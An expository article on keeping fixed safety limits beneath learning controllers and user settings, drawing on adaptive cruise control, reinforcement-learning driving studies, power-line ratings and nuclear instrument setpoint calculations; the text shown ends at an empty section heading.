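# Fixed Safety Floors Beneath Adaptive Automation and User Settings

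## What a fixed safety floor is and why adaptive systems push against it

A fixed safety floor is a limit that designers set on an automated system and that ordinary operation cannot change, even when the software learns, an optimiser searches for better performance or a user changes the settings. The term also covers upper limits, such as the largest dose an insulin pump may deliver or the highest speed a robot arm may reach near people. Engineers have built such limits into power stations, chemical plants and aircraft for decades. Adaptive automation puts a new kind of pressure on them because it searches for improvement, and much of the available improvement lies right next to the limit.

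Adaptive cruise control brakes and accelerates a car to hold a chosen distance to the vehicle ahead. Suppose the system learns how closely its driver likes to follow, but may never aim for a gap shorter than a fixed minimum of 1.0 second. Engineers usually measure this gap in seconds, as the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, so 25 metres at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) is 1.0 second. The shortest setting on ordinary cars is already about 1.0 second. Hyundai's *Smart Cruise Control settings*, a page of its owner's manual, lists four distances, which at 90 km/h range from about 53 metres down to about 25 metres.

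*Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, built in a driving simulator, that learns how closely a driver likes to follow other cars. While the driver follows traffic by hand, the software records speeds and distances and infers a table of the driver's preferred distance at each speed. Once cruise control is on, the software shortens the preferred gap in the table when the driver presses the accelerator and lengthens it when the driver brakes. As a last step, it applies the floor by raising any entry below a minimum time gap to that minimum, and it also lowers any entry above a maximum. Without these limits, an emergency or a driver's mistake could leave a dangerous value in the table. Across five test drivers, the share of time with a foot on a pedal averaged 20.3% under ordinary fixed settings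 and 7.5% with the full system. The trial was small, but it suggests that drivers like a car that adapts to them. It provides no evidence about the minimum, because both of its measures counted driver interventions.

The cruise control here is a learning controller, meaning automation that changes its own behaviour from data, either during use or through retraining between releases. Adjusting it to one driver is personalization, whether the driver picks a setting with a button or the software infers a preference from how the driver uses the pedals. The safety floor is the minimum gap of 1.0 second. The safety margin is the distance between where a system operates and where harm begins. If any gap under 0.7 seconds would lead to a collision when the car ahead brakes hard, a driver who follows at 1.6 seconds has a margin of 0.9 seconds, and one who follows at the floor has 0.3. On a wet road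 the 0.7 might become 1.1, which would leave no margin at the floor because the floor stays at 1.0.

A safety floor has to be a hard limit, which blocks an action, because a soft limit only warns the user and lets them proceed. If a car chimes when the driver asks for a following gap shorter than 1.2 seconds but then allows it, 1.2 seconds is a soft limit. If the car will not go below 1.0 seconds however often the driver presses the button, 1.0 seconds is a hard limit.

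Some production cars already learn what following distance to keep. Kia's manual page *Based on driving style* describes cruise control that keeps learning the driver's distance, acceleration and reaction speed whenever the driver is driving. Hyundai Motor Group, announcing a system of the same type, said that it had programmed the software to avoid learning unsafe driving patterns. This protection works only for patterns that somebody recognised as unsafe beforehand, whereas a fixed floor limits the system's output whatever it has learned.

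### Fixed numbers, fixed rules and interlocks

The simplest safety floor is a fixed number, such as a minimum gap of 1.0 second to the vehicle ahead. The distance this requires increases with speed (25 metres at 90 km/h and 36 at 130), but it doesn't depend on how fast the vehicle ahead is going. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, one second behind a lorry doing 15, meets the limit but would hit the lorry in two seconds if neither changed speed.

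A fixed rule deals with this by fixing a formula and letting its value vary with conditions. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025), which trains a driving policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), keeps safety out of the reward altogether and imposes a braking rule:

$$\min\left(\Delta x,\ \Delta x + \frac{v_L^2}{2b} - \frac{v_F^2}{2b}\right) > \Delta x_{\text{safe}}$$

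Here $\Delta x$ is the present distance, $v_L$ and $v_F$ are the speeds of the leading and following vehicles, $b$ is the hardest braking either can manage and $\Delta x_{\text{safe}}$ is a minimum distance. The distance must be at least $\Delta x_{\text{safe}}$ now and after both vehicles have braked to a stop. With $b$ at 6 m/s², the car behind the slow lorry needs 75 metres to stop and the lorry about 19. The rule requires 56 metres plus the minimum, whereas the one-second floor allowed 30.

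The formula also includes no reaction delay and assumes equal brakes. If both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second, the braking distances therefore cancel and the rule requires only the minimum distance, perhaps a couple of metres. A rule fixes a set of assumptions, which need as much scrutiny as a fixed number would. The inputs need protection too, because if the learning controller supplies the estimate of $b$, its learning changes the floor.

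An interlock is a device or piece of logic that prevents a hazardous action unless stated conditions hold. For example, the car cannot switch on its learned gap unless the radar is returning valid readings. The interlock does not set a value for the gap itself. Other protective functions act when a measurement reaches a certain value, called the setpoint. Automatic emergency braking that fires when the predicted time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds has a setpoint of 1.5 seconds. The car needs emergency braking as well as its floor, because the floor in the example governs only the gap that the cruise control aims for. When the car ahead brakes hard, the actual gap can fall to half a second even though every entry in the table is still valid.

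### Why the best permitted gap is the smallest one

Suppose a car maker or a road authority tunes the gap to get as many cars as possible down a lane. Kesting, Treiber and colleagues, in *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics*, give a formula for a lane's theoretical capacity, which simplifies to

$$Q(T) = \frac{v}{vT + \ell}$$

where $T$ is the time gap, $v$ the speed and $\ell$ the length of road that each car takes up at a standstill. They use 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second), a 5-metre car and 2 metres between stationary cars, so $\ell$ is 7 metres. The problem is to maximise $Q(T)$ subject to $T \ge T_{\min}$. The slope of $Q$ is $-v^2/(vT+\ell)^2$, which is negative for every $T$. There is no gap at which shortening stops paying, so the solution is $T = T_{\min}$, whatever $T_{\min}$ happens to be.

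| Minimum gap (s) | Lane capacity at that gap (cars per hour) | Gain from cutting a further 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1,629 | 77 |
| 1.5 | 2,105 | 131 |
| 1.0 | 2,975 | 268 |
| 0.5 | 5,070 | 831 |

The right-hand column shows the gain from lowering the floor slightly, which economists would call the floor's shadow price. This gain grows as the floor drops, so lowering the limit from 1.5 seconds to 1.0 doubles the gain from lowering it again.

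This objective leaves out crashes. If they are included, as $Q(T) - c\,p(T)$, where $p$ is the probability of a crash and $c$ is the penalty for one, the optimal gap can be well above the floor, at the point where the extra throughput from a shorter gap no longer justifies the extra risk. But $p$ is hard to estimate because crashes are rare. If a fleet has driven at gaps of 1.2, then 1.1, then 1.0 seconds without a crash, $p$ appears to be zero at all three, and an optimiser using that data will again maximise $Q$ alone.

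An adaptive system may still push against a safety limit when its training penalises crashes. *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (Hegde and Bouroche, 2025) describes simulated cars trained to merge from a slip road, with a reward based on speed, headway, waiting time and collision avoidance. In moderate traffic, the learned policy pushed cars toward the 0.5-second limit on the gap between them because doing so increased the reward. When nothing enforced the limit, cars broke it often, and the best policies averaged 6.3 crashes over 100 test episodes in light traffic and 5 in moderate traffic. When a separate safety filter corrected commands that would have broken the limit, the gap never fell below 0.5 seconds during training checks, and there were no crashes in the final tests. The filtered cars were slightly faster than the others in light traffic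 and only 0.78 metres per second slower in moderate traffic. All the simulated cars shared their positions with each other instantly and perfectly, which real cars will not do.

A planner that gives safety a fixed weight can still trade it for other goals, so the weight does not act as a floor. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car that learns how much its passenger cares about speed, smoothness and motion sickness, while the weight on collision risk stays at one half. For a simulated passenger who cared only about speed and was prone to motion sickness, the lowest time to collision on each trip averaged 1.55 seconds, although the penalty began at 5 seconds. A separate supervisor had to change the planned command at 4.3% of control steps on those trips, against 0.6% for an equally sickness-prone passenger who wanted comfort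 as well as speed. There were no collisions, but the difference in preferences changed the demand rate, which is how often conditions required the protection to act, about sevenfold.

Shorter gaps have a drawback even when no crash occurs. El-Baklish (2024), in *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency*, notes that they raise concerns about string stability, the ability of a line of cars to damp out a disturbance instead of amplifying it. Kesting and colleagues found the same tendency in their simulations. Real capacity fell further below the formula as gaps shrank, so the table's figures are upper limits, but maximum flow still rose. *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (2009) likewise concludes that only smaller gaps raise throughput efficiently. Over the range these models covered, instability reduced the gain from shorter gaps but did not reverse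 it.

Some of the pressure to lower a safety floor is legitimate. A project report for Caltrans, California's transport department, describes test cars with gap settings of 1.1 to 2.2 seconds under ordinary adaptive cruise control and 0.6 to 1.1 seconds once the cars could communicate. The settings were shorter because the connected system performed better in track tests. A minimum gap that was right for the older hardware may be needlessly long for the newer.

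Personalisation can bring a car to its safety floor even without a traffic planner. Kesting and colleagues report that in dense but flowing traffic on German and Dutch motorways, the most common time gap is around 0.9 seconds, and some drivers follow at 0.3 seconds. A car with a one-second minimum that copied the most typical of these drivers would therefore stay at that minimum. It is better to assume that an adaptive controller will operate at its floor for hours at a time, and to ask whether that is acceptable, although designers sometimes expect a system to reach its limit only rarely.

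### Migration toward the boundary

The argument so far assumes an explicit objective and a constraint that holds. Most workplaces have no such equations, but they still drift toward their limits. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives the standard account of this drift. It describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of functionally acceptable performance, beyond which people may lose control of the process. People constantly vary how they work within this space, and Rasmussen compares these small variations to the random motion of gas molecules. But management pushes for lower costs and workers find ways that take less effort. Both pressures move work away from the first two boundaries and toward the third, without anyone having to decide to take more risk.

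In this model, unlike in the optimisation, people often cannot see the boundary. Hazardous plants have several layers of defence, so a breach in one layer has no visible effect, and how far one person can safely go depends on what others have already done to the remaining layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had added equipment weight, tolerated overloaded lorries and excess passengers, and put the crew under time pressure. Each was making a sensible local saving without seeing the whole situation.

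The other is that the pressure can also change the floor itself. The equations treat $T_{\min}$ as given, but in a company, people under the same cost pressure as everyone else choose it, and they can reconsider that choice or grant a waiver, a formal permission to operate outside a requirement. Preventing software from crossing the floor doesn't prevent people from moving it, and the right-hand column of the table gives a rough idea of how much they will want to.

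Rasmussen is sceptical of adding margin because people adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns counter this drift only while they are sustained. He prefers to identify the boundary explicitly, make it visible and let people learn to handle work near it. He argues that operating close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin that erodes unpredictably. This is a reason to make a floor explicit and to avoid setting it too cautiously. If a car enforced a 2.5-second minimum, many drivers would probably switch the system off and lose the floor's protection.

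Rasmussen draws on court reports from accidents, including Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, and interprets them as the result of systematic migration rather than coincidence. But accidents are a selected sample, so they cannot show how many organisations felt the same pressures and did not drift. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. This is good evidence that his account is coherent but weak evidence that organisations behave this way, because the simulation starts from his assumptions.

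Individuals also adapt through risk compensation, which means they tend to trade part of a safety gain for something else they value, such as speed or attention to something other than the road. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, which found that drivers sped more with adaptive cruise control than without it. Compensation usually cancels only part of a gain, but a floor on the following gap does not limit it. A car following at exactly 1.0 second carries about 40% more kinetic energy at 130 km/h than at 110 km/h, and it complies with the floor at both speeds.

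## Deciding which limits to fix and which to let adapt

A minimum following gap does not limit speed, so a cautious designer might also set fixed limits on speed, acceleration and lane position. Each added limit reduces what the automation could usefully learn. Four questions help identify the limits worth fixing despite this loss. Is the harm severe or irreversible? Are failures too rare to learn from? Does the risk fall on people who did not choose the setting? Can the system measure compliance in real time?

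The table applies these tests to the following gap, a reactor trip and a heated car seat. A reactor trip automatically shuts down the reactor by sending neutron-absorbing rods into the core when a measurement such as power or coolant pressure reaches its setpoint.

| Test | Following gap | Reactor trip | Seat heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or irreversible harm | Yes, a motorway collision can kill | Yes, damaged fuel can release radioactive material | No, except near the top of the range |
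| Failures too rare to learn from | Yes | Yes | No, the driver corrects it within minutes |
| Risk to people who did not choose | Yes, passengers and people in other cars | Yes, workers and neighbours | No |
| Compliance measurable in real time | Yes, by radar and speed sensors | Yes, by instruments on the core and coolant | Yes, by a thermometer in the seat |

Severity and rarity matter because learning software improves by making mistakes and correcting them. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many safe reinforcement learning methods tolerate temporary violations during training. They assume that software learns to be safe by experiencing unsafe outcomes, which may be unacceptable when those outcomes can kill someone.

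Seat heating suits learning well because a driver who finds the seat too hot can turn it down after a minute of discomfort. But a very hot seat can burn someone who has lost sensation in their legs and so won't turn it down. The manufacturer should therefore fix a maximum temperature and let the software learn freely below it. Many comfort settings divide this way, so it helps to apply the tests to parts of a range as well as to whole settings. The EU's machinery regulation similarly bars changes to settings that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.

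The consent test is about who bears the risk. A driver who follows 0.6 seconds behind another car is also choosing that risk for the family in it. An insulin pump is a harder case, because the user bears nearly all the risk and may know their own body better than the manufacturer does. The severity of an overdose is a reason to fix a maximum dose, but the user's consent matters too, which is a reason to give them and their doctor a say in what that maximum is.

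Measurability determines what form a floor can take, not whether a limit should be fixed. A car seat's position can be measured too, but it doesn't need a fixed limit. "At most one fatal crash per hundred million kilometres" cannot be a floor, because no sensor can measure it when the car has to act. Designers have to translate the goal into something the car can measure, such as the gap to the vehicle ahead, and an optimiser can then exploit any risk that measure leaves out. Where no good measurement exists, as with a driver's drowsiness, it may be safer to restrict the activity itself.

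### What a clean record can show

Driving 10,000 hours with a 1.0-second minimum and no crash gives a fleet little support for lowering the minimum to 0.9 seconds, as a short calculation shows. Arguments for lowering a floor often start with such a record.

Suppose crashes happen independently at a constant rate of $r$ per hour. The probability of no crash in $n$ hours is then $e^{-rn}$. A high rate would make a clean record unlikely, so the 95% upper bound on $r$ is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

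$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed it in 1975, and drug regulators use it to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody saw in trials. The numerator is 3 for 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* notes that the underlying expression also works for other confidence levels, and at 99% the numerator is 4.6.

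After 10,000 hours without a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is 3 per 10,000 hours, or one crash every 3,333 hours. At that rate, someone who drives 400 hours a year would crash about every eight years, and the fleet's record cannot rule that out. Showing a rate below one crash per million hours would take three million crash-free hours, or 3,000 hours in each of a thousand cars.

The record is even less useful for comparing two floors. Suppose that cutting the gap to 0.9 seconds would double the crash rate from one to two per million hours. A fleet would complete 10,000 hours without a crash about 99% of the time at the lower rate and 98% of the time at the higher one, so a crash-free trial at 0.9 seconds would be almost no evidence about whether the risk had doubled. The fleet in the example collected its record at 1.0 second, which makes it even weaker evidence about a 0.9-second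 gap.

What happened during those hours also matters. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. For a fleet, this means asking whether the logs would record a minor collision and how much of the driving was at the floor. If the cars spent only 200 of the 10,000 hours at the minimum gap, the bound on the crash rate there is 3 in 200, or one crash every 67 hours.

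The rule gives an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are. A clean record therefore doesn't show that a floor is too low either. Justifying a change takes other evidence, such as braking tests or better hardware like that of the connected cars in the Caltrans report. Near misses can help because they are much more common than crashes, but only if the two have similar causes.

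### The case for limits that adapt

A fixed limit suits one set of conditions. Raising the minimum following gap from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds everywhere would restore the safety margin lost on wet roads, but would make gaps longer than necessary on dry ones. Fixed limits can also cause harm directly. For example, fixed protection settings on power lines can disconnect working equipment and help a blackout spread. Regulators already accept some variation, and a UN rule for automated driving sets a minimum following distance that depends on speed.

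Some researchers would go much further and let software adjust the limits as conditions change. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, argues that fixed constraints fail in two ways. A limit may no longer match what is safe once conditions change, or conditions may change faster than the software can adjust. The proposed system, LILAC+, estimates current conditions, forecasts the next ones and builds three constraints from them.

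- A context constraint sets thresholds for the gap ahead, the time to collision, the merging gap and the closing speed. Forecasts of dense or aggressive traffic can make them stricter.
- An adaptation-speed constraint divides how fast conditions are about to change by how fast the software can safely adapt. If this ratio, $\rho$, is above 1, the thresholds tighten.
- A budget constraint takes a total allowance of safety cost for the whole run and shares out what remains among the steps still to come.

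At each step, the strictest of the three applies, and a safety filter replaces any command that would break it. The budget constraint allows a cost at each step of

$$\tau = \frac{B}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha R+\beta\max(0,\rho-1)}$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget, $N$ the number of steps left and $R$ the predicted risk, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the allowance responds to risk and to rapid change. With 10 units of budget and 100 steps left, the allowance is 0.1 per step in calm conditions. If predicted risk brings the denominator to 2, the allowance halves to 0.05.

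Tomashevskiy tested the system in a simulator where a car merges onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise change. The results below are averages over 30 runs under the strongest changes. A violation is a time step when the car breaks a safety requirement, and the reward is the simulator's driving performance score.

| Controller | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
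| No safety constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive constraints | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Adapting the constraints cut violations by about two thirds compared with the fixed ones, but lowered the reward by 8%. The fixed constraints had already removed 97% of the violations, however, and the comparison includes only one fixed specification. A stricter one might have matched the adaptive system, and Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the work needs stronger baselines. The software also read the traffic and noise conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them, sometimes through sensors degraded by bad weather, and the safety argument depends on inferring them correctly.

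LILAC+ fixes only its high-level goals, such as avoiding collisions, and the size of the total budget. Every threshold that the car enforces can move, and two of the mechanisms can loosen limits after a good run. The software estimates its ability to adapt from the largest recent change that it handled without an emergency fallback, so a single success in difficult conditions can relax the adaptation-speed constraint. The budget can also loosen, because if the car incurs no cost for the first 50 of its 100 steps, all 10 units remain for the other 50 and the allowance per step doubles to 0.2. Carrying over unused budget makes sense for harm that accumulates, such as a radiation dose. But an hour without a collision does not make the next hour's close following any safer, and assuming that it does is the same inference from a clean record that the rule of three guards against.

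LILAC+ already combines its constraints by taking the strictest, so a designer could simply add a fixed one, such as a gap of at least 1.0 second. The adaptive constraints could then tighten the limit but never loosen it past this floor. The car would lose any benefit of going below the floor in excellent conditions, which seems a reasonable trade-off for any limit that passes the four tests.

Another option is to keep the limit still and adapt how early the system steps in. Cao and colleagues do this by blending the learned command with a command from a safe backup controller:

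$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learned}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 and increases as the car or other controlled system approaches a fixed minimum margin. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the learned command has half its usual influence and the variance of its random exploration falls to a quarter, so the software experiments less as the danger grows. Cao and colleagues tested this in simulations and on a real cart that balances a pole, a much simpler system than a car in traffic.

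### Letting a passenger's words move the limit

The software can also adapt to what the user wants. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car that keeps to its lane on roads with uncertain grip while a passenger comments in ordinary language on how it drives. A large language model turns each comment into settings for the next run. It sets how far the car may stray from the centre of the lane (3, 5 or 10 metres), estimates how slippery the road is, and chooses two settings for how much to trust that estimate and the car's own measurements.

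A probabilistic safety certificate then checks each command. It relies on $\Psi$, the estimated probability that the car will stay within the permitted distance for the next several seconds. The experiments set the required probability at 0.9, and the certificate imposes the condition

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Psi_{\text{next}}]-\Psi}{\Delta t} \ge -a\,(\Psi-0.9)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\Psi$ is 0.98, with steps of 0.1 seconds and $a=1$, the next command may lower the expected probability by at most 0.008. At exactly 0.9, it may not lower it at all, and below 0.9 it has to raise it. Wang and colleagues prove that if the car starts above 0.9 and every command meets this condition, the expected probability never falls below 0.9. The proof concerns an average over possible journeys, so a particular journey can still go below.

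The car did respond to its passengers. On simulated ice, they asked for aggressive driving in the first run and caution in the second. Across five language models, the car's average distance from the lane centre was 29% to 57% lower in the second run, and its speed was 5% to 18% lower. It stayed within 3 metres of the centre 96% to 100% of the time, compared with 39% to 72% for two other control methods. When passengers falsely insisted that the icy road was dry, the initial estimate of friction was far too high, but the car's own measurements brought it down to about the true value, and the car stayed within 3 metres of the centre at least 94% of the time.

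The theory allows a user to specify the required probability, but in the experiments it was fixed at 0.9 and the language model could not change it. The passenger's words could still change the distance from the lane centre that the 0.9 applied to. A motorway lane is roughly 3.5 metres wide, so a car 3 metres off centre is already in the next lane, and one 10 metres off may have left the road. A 90% chance of staying within 10 metres is a much weaker guarantee than a 90% chance of staying within 3. One of the test instructions was "Reduce safety margin for faster results." The car usually stayed within 3 metres even after requests like this, but if the language model had chosen 10 metres, the certificate would not have required the car to stay within 3.

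A 0.9 probability of safety is also too low for a real floor. In one set of tests, the certificate covered the next 7.5 seconds. An hour has 480 such periods, so a car running exactly at the limit could leave its permitted band about 48 times an hour. The guarantee doesn't cover every starting condition either. Of the 108 combinations of road and settings in the main comparison, Wang and colleagues classed 71 as infeasible because no method achieved even a 0.3 probability of safety.

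A probability can work as a fixed limit if the event it describes is also fixed. Here that would mean fixing the maximum distance at a value that keeps the car in its lane and letting the passenger's comments affect only speed and smoothness.

### A fixed rule with a moving value

Power companies have a more mature version of an adaptive limit. A transmission line heats up as it carries current, and its rating is the most power it can carry without exceeding safe limits, usually the wire's maximum temperature. Cold air cools the line faster, so it can safely carry more power in winter. Yet many companies calculated ratings from an assumed air temperature that they changed at most once a season.

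A simplified model shows the size of the error. If a wire loses heat in proportion to the difference between its temperature and that of the air, the largest safe current is

$$I_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\,(T_{\max}-T_{\text{air}})}{R}}$$

where $R$ is the wire's electrical resistance and $k$ measures how readily it sheds heat. Take a maximum wire temperature of 75°C and an assumed air temperature of 40°C. When the air is actually at 20°C, the line can carry 25% more than its rating. When the air reaches 45°C, it can safely carry 7% less, and the fixed rating is then the dangerous one.

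The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission in the United States, addressed both errors in Order 881, *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022). The order requires companies to use ambient-adjusted ratings for transmission service over the next ten days. They must recalculate these ratings at least every hour from an up-to-date temperature forecast and assume no solar heating at night. They use seasonal ratings beyond ten days, or whenever an hourly rating is unavailable.

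The rating can therefore change 24 times a day, but companies must calculate it by a fixed, written method. They may substitute a temporary rating when safety or reliability requires it, but they must record the reason and the start and end times. If a company decides that temperature does not affect a line, it must reconsider that exception at least every five years. Companies must keep records of ratings and methods for five years, so an outsider with access can check which limit applied at a given hour and why.

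Ampacimon, which sells grid technology, estimates that adjusted ratings can raise capacity by 15% to 40% over fixed ratings, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. In the Midwest, an independent market monitor estimated that the lack of temperature-adjusted and emergency ratings cost customers an extra half a billion dollars between 2023 and 2024, according to a commissioner's statement that FERC published in 2025. But implementation has been slow. In March 2026, PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, became the first operator to fully adopt hourly ratings. FERC has given the operators in New York and the Midwest until the end of 2028.

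FERC's rule avoids the main weaknesses of the two experimental systems. Its input is air temperature, which forecasters can predict well and which neither the grid operator nor its customers can influence. Established physics links temperature to rating, so nobody has to infer the relationship from an accident-free record. Adding wind and sunlight intensity would make the ratings more accurate, but FERC declined to require this in Order 881 because it lacked enough evidence. It proposed such a requirement only in 2024.

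A car maker could use the same arrangement for the following gap, although a car usually cannot measure its tyres' grip until it brakes or corners hard. A written rule could avoid estimating grip by setting the minimum gap at 1.0 second on a dry road and 1.5 seconds when the rain sensor detects water, the outside temperature is near freezing, or either sensor has failed. The learning controller could choose any longer gap but could not affect the two minimums or the readings that select between them.

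## Setting the value of the limit

The minimum gaps of 1.0 and 1.5 seconds in the earlier examples are round numbers. Someone who has to defend a real limit needs to derive it, starting from the point where harm begins and working back through the delays and errors that occur before the protection takes effect. Nuclear engineers have a written procedure for this, and automated driving researchers have a formula. In both cases, one or two assumptions determine most of the result.

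### From the safety limit to the setpoint

The US rule on reactor limits, 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR, *Technical specifications*), starts from the safety limit, a limit on an important measurement, such as coolant pressure, that protects one of the barriers holding in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, its owner must shut it down and may not restart it without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule also requires automatic protection that corrects the problem before the measurement reaches the safety limit.

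Pressure can keep rising after a trip starts, because the rods take time to drop and the fuel goes on producing heat. Engineers therefore calculate the analytical limit, the highest pressure at which a trip can start and still keep the pressure under the safety limit. For example, if the safety limit were 100 units and the pressure could climb 5 more after the trip starts, the analytical limit would be 95.

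This calculation normally leaves out instrument error, as Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012), written for a planned reactor called mPower, explains. But an instrument that trips at a reading of exactly 95 would act too late about half the time, because its reading is sometimes below the true pressure. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft guide that the commission never finalised, separates the setpoint, which engineers measure in a test, from the trip point, which is the true pressure when the instrument trips in operation:

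$$\text{trip point} = \text{measured setpoint} + \text{unknown error}$$

Because the trip point varies randomly while the setpoint is fixed, the setpoint must be far enough below 95 to cover the error.

Suppose the instrument is accurate to within 1.0 unit, drifts by up to 1.2 between calibrations, and varies by up to 0.8 with the temperature around it. Each figure covers 95% of cases, and each error is as likely to be high as low. Engineers combine such errors by root-sum-square, which means squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root:

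$$U = \sqrt{1.0^2 + 1.2^2 + 0.8^2} = \sqrt{3.08} \approx 1.76$$

The highest acceptable setpoint is 95 minus 1.76, or about 93.2. Adding the three errors directly would give 3.0 and a setpoint of 92.0, but that assumes all three reach their worst values together and in the same direction.

Root-sum-square is valid only for independent random errors. Babcock & Wilcox's method adds together errors that share a cause, then squares the sum. It also adds any bias, an error that always goes in the same direction, in full at the end. The table applies each of these changes separately to the example.

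| Change to the example | Total allowance | Highest setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 | 93.2 |
| Accuracy and temperature errors share a cause | 2.16 | 92.8 |
| The instrument also reads 0.5 too low | 2.26 | 92.7 |
| Drift doubles from 1.2 to 2.4 | 2.72 | 92.2 |

Doubling the drift lowers the setpoint by one unit, because squaring the errors gives the largest one disproportionate weight. Drift now accounts for 78% of the sum of squares. Halving the accuracy error to 0.5 would raise the setpoint by only 0.14 units, so money spent on a more accurate sensor would mostly be wasted until the drift is reduced.

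Drift can double when a plant calibrates its instruments every 24 months instead of every 12, though whether it does is a long-standing dispute. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), the final guide, gives the example of a manufacturer that specifies 0.25% drift per six months for an instrument that will run for 24. Multiplying by four gives 1.0%, while combining the four periods by root-sum-square gives 0.5%. Multiplying is right for a sensor that ages steadily in one direction, and root-sum-square is right for one that drifts at random. In the worked example, root-sum-square would make the two-year drift 1.7 instead of 2.4 and leave the setpoint at about 92.8. The choice should depend on calibration records, because the two results can differ by more than all the other errors combined.

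The 95% figures also come from limited data. The 2021 guide endorses an industry standard under which each random error estimate must cover 95% of cases with 95% confidence, so an engineer with few calibration records has to allow for the chance that they understate the true error. For normally distributed errors, the estimate is 1.96 standard deviations with unlimited data, about 2.2 with 100 records and about 3.4 with ten. If ten records show a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate is therefore 1.7, compared with 1.0 if the same figure came from unlimited data. Where the data cannot support a statistical estimate, the standard requires a bounding value and a written reason for it.

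Even then, a single instrument set at 93.2 would trip above the analytical limit about one time in 40, because half of the uncovered 5% falls on the dangerous side. This is one reason reactors have several instruments for each important measurement.

According to the International Society of Automation's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), which the NRC endorses, setpoints most often drifted out of compliance because plants had allowed too little margin for error. Some plants had set the instrument to the same number as the limit in their operating licence. Digital equipment helps only partly, because software stores a setpoint exactly but the sensor that feeds it still drifts.

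The errors also determine how engineers check the instrument later. At each calibration, technicians measure where it trips and compare this with where they left it. In the example, accuracy and drift could together explain a change of about 1.6 units. Temperature error is left out because the temperature is roughly the same at each test. An instrument found tripping at 94.9 is still below the analytical limit, but it has moved by 1.7 and needs investigating. So does one found at 91.5, although it has moved in the safe direction, because it isn't behaving as the calculation assumed. According to the 2014 draft, overestimating the errors makes the setpoint safer but the check weaker, because a wide tolerance hides a faulty instrument.

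### Moving the operating point closer

The operating point is the pressure at which the plant normally runs. An optimiser that cannot change the setpoint may still be free to move the operating point towards it, which raises both output and the number of false trips. Suppose the reading varies around the operating point with a standard deviation of 1.0, and that each hour is one independent chance of crossing the setpoint.

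| Operating point | False trips per year, setpoint 93.2 | False trips per year, setpoint 92.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 0.0009 | 0.12 |
| 89 | 0.12 | 6 |
| 90 | 6 | 122 |

Each unit gained multiplies false trips by at least 20. Real plants have more large disturbances than a normal distribution predicts, so the figures for 88 are probably far too low, but the steep rise is realistic.

If output is proportional to the operating point and each false trip loses a day's production, moving from 89 to 89.5 gains about two days of output a year and loses less than one. Moving from 89.5 to 90 gains another two days and loses five. An optimiser that counts these losses would therefore set the operating point near 89.5, with about one false trip a year. If the drift doubles and the setpoint falls to 92.2, the best operating point falls to about 88.5, and the plant loses about four days of output a year.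 That loss is a good reason to buy a better instrument, but it also gives people a reason to argue for a smaller allowance.

Running closer to the setpoint also makes real demands on the protection more frequent. A disturbance that adds 4 units of pressure trips a plant running at 90, which reaches 94, but not one running at 88, which reaches only 92. If the protection fails once in a thousand demands, going from one demand in ten years to one a year raises the risk of an unprotected event tenfold, even though the setpoint hasn't changed.

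In 2026, the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing rules, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would remove "unnecessary conservatism". A written setpoint calculation helps in such arguments because it separates the part of a margin that covers measured error from the part added as a precaution.

### How braking assumptions set the following gap

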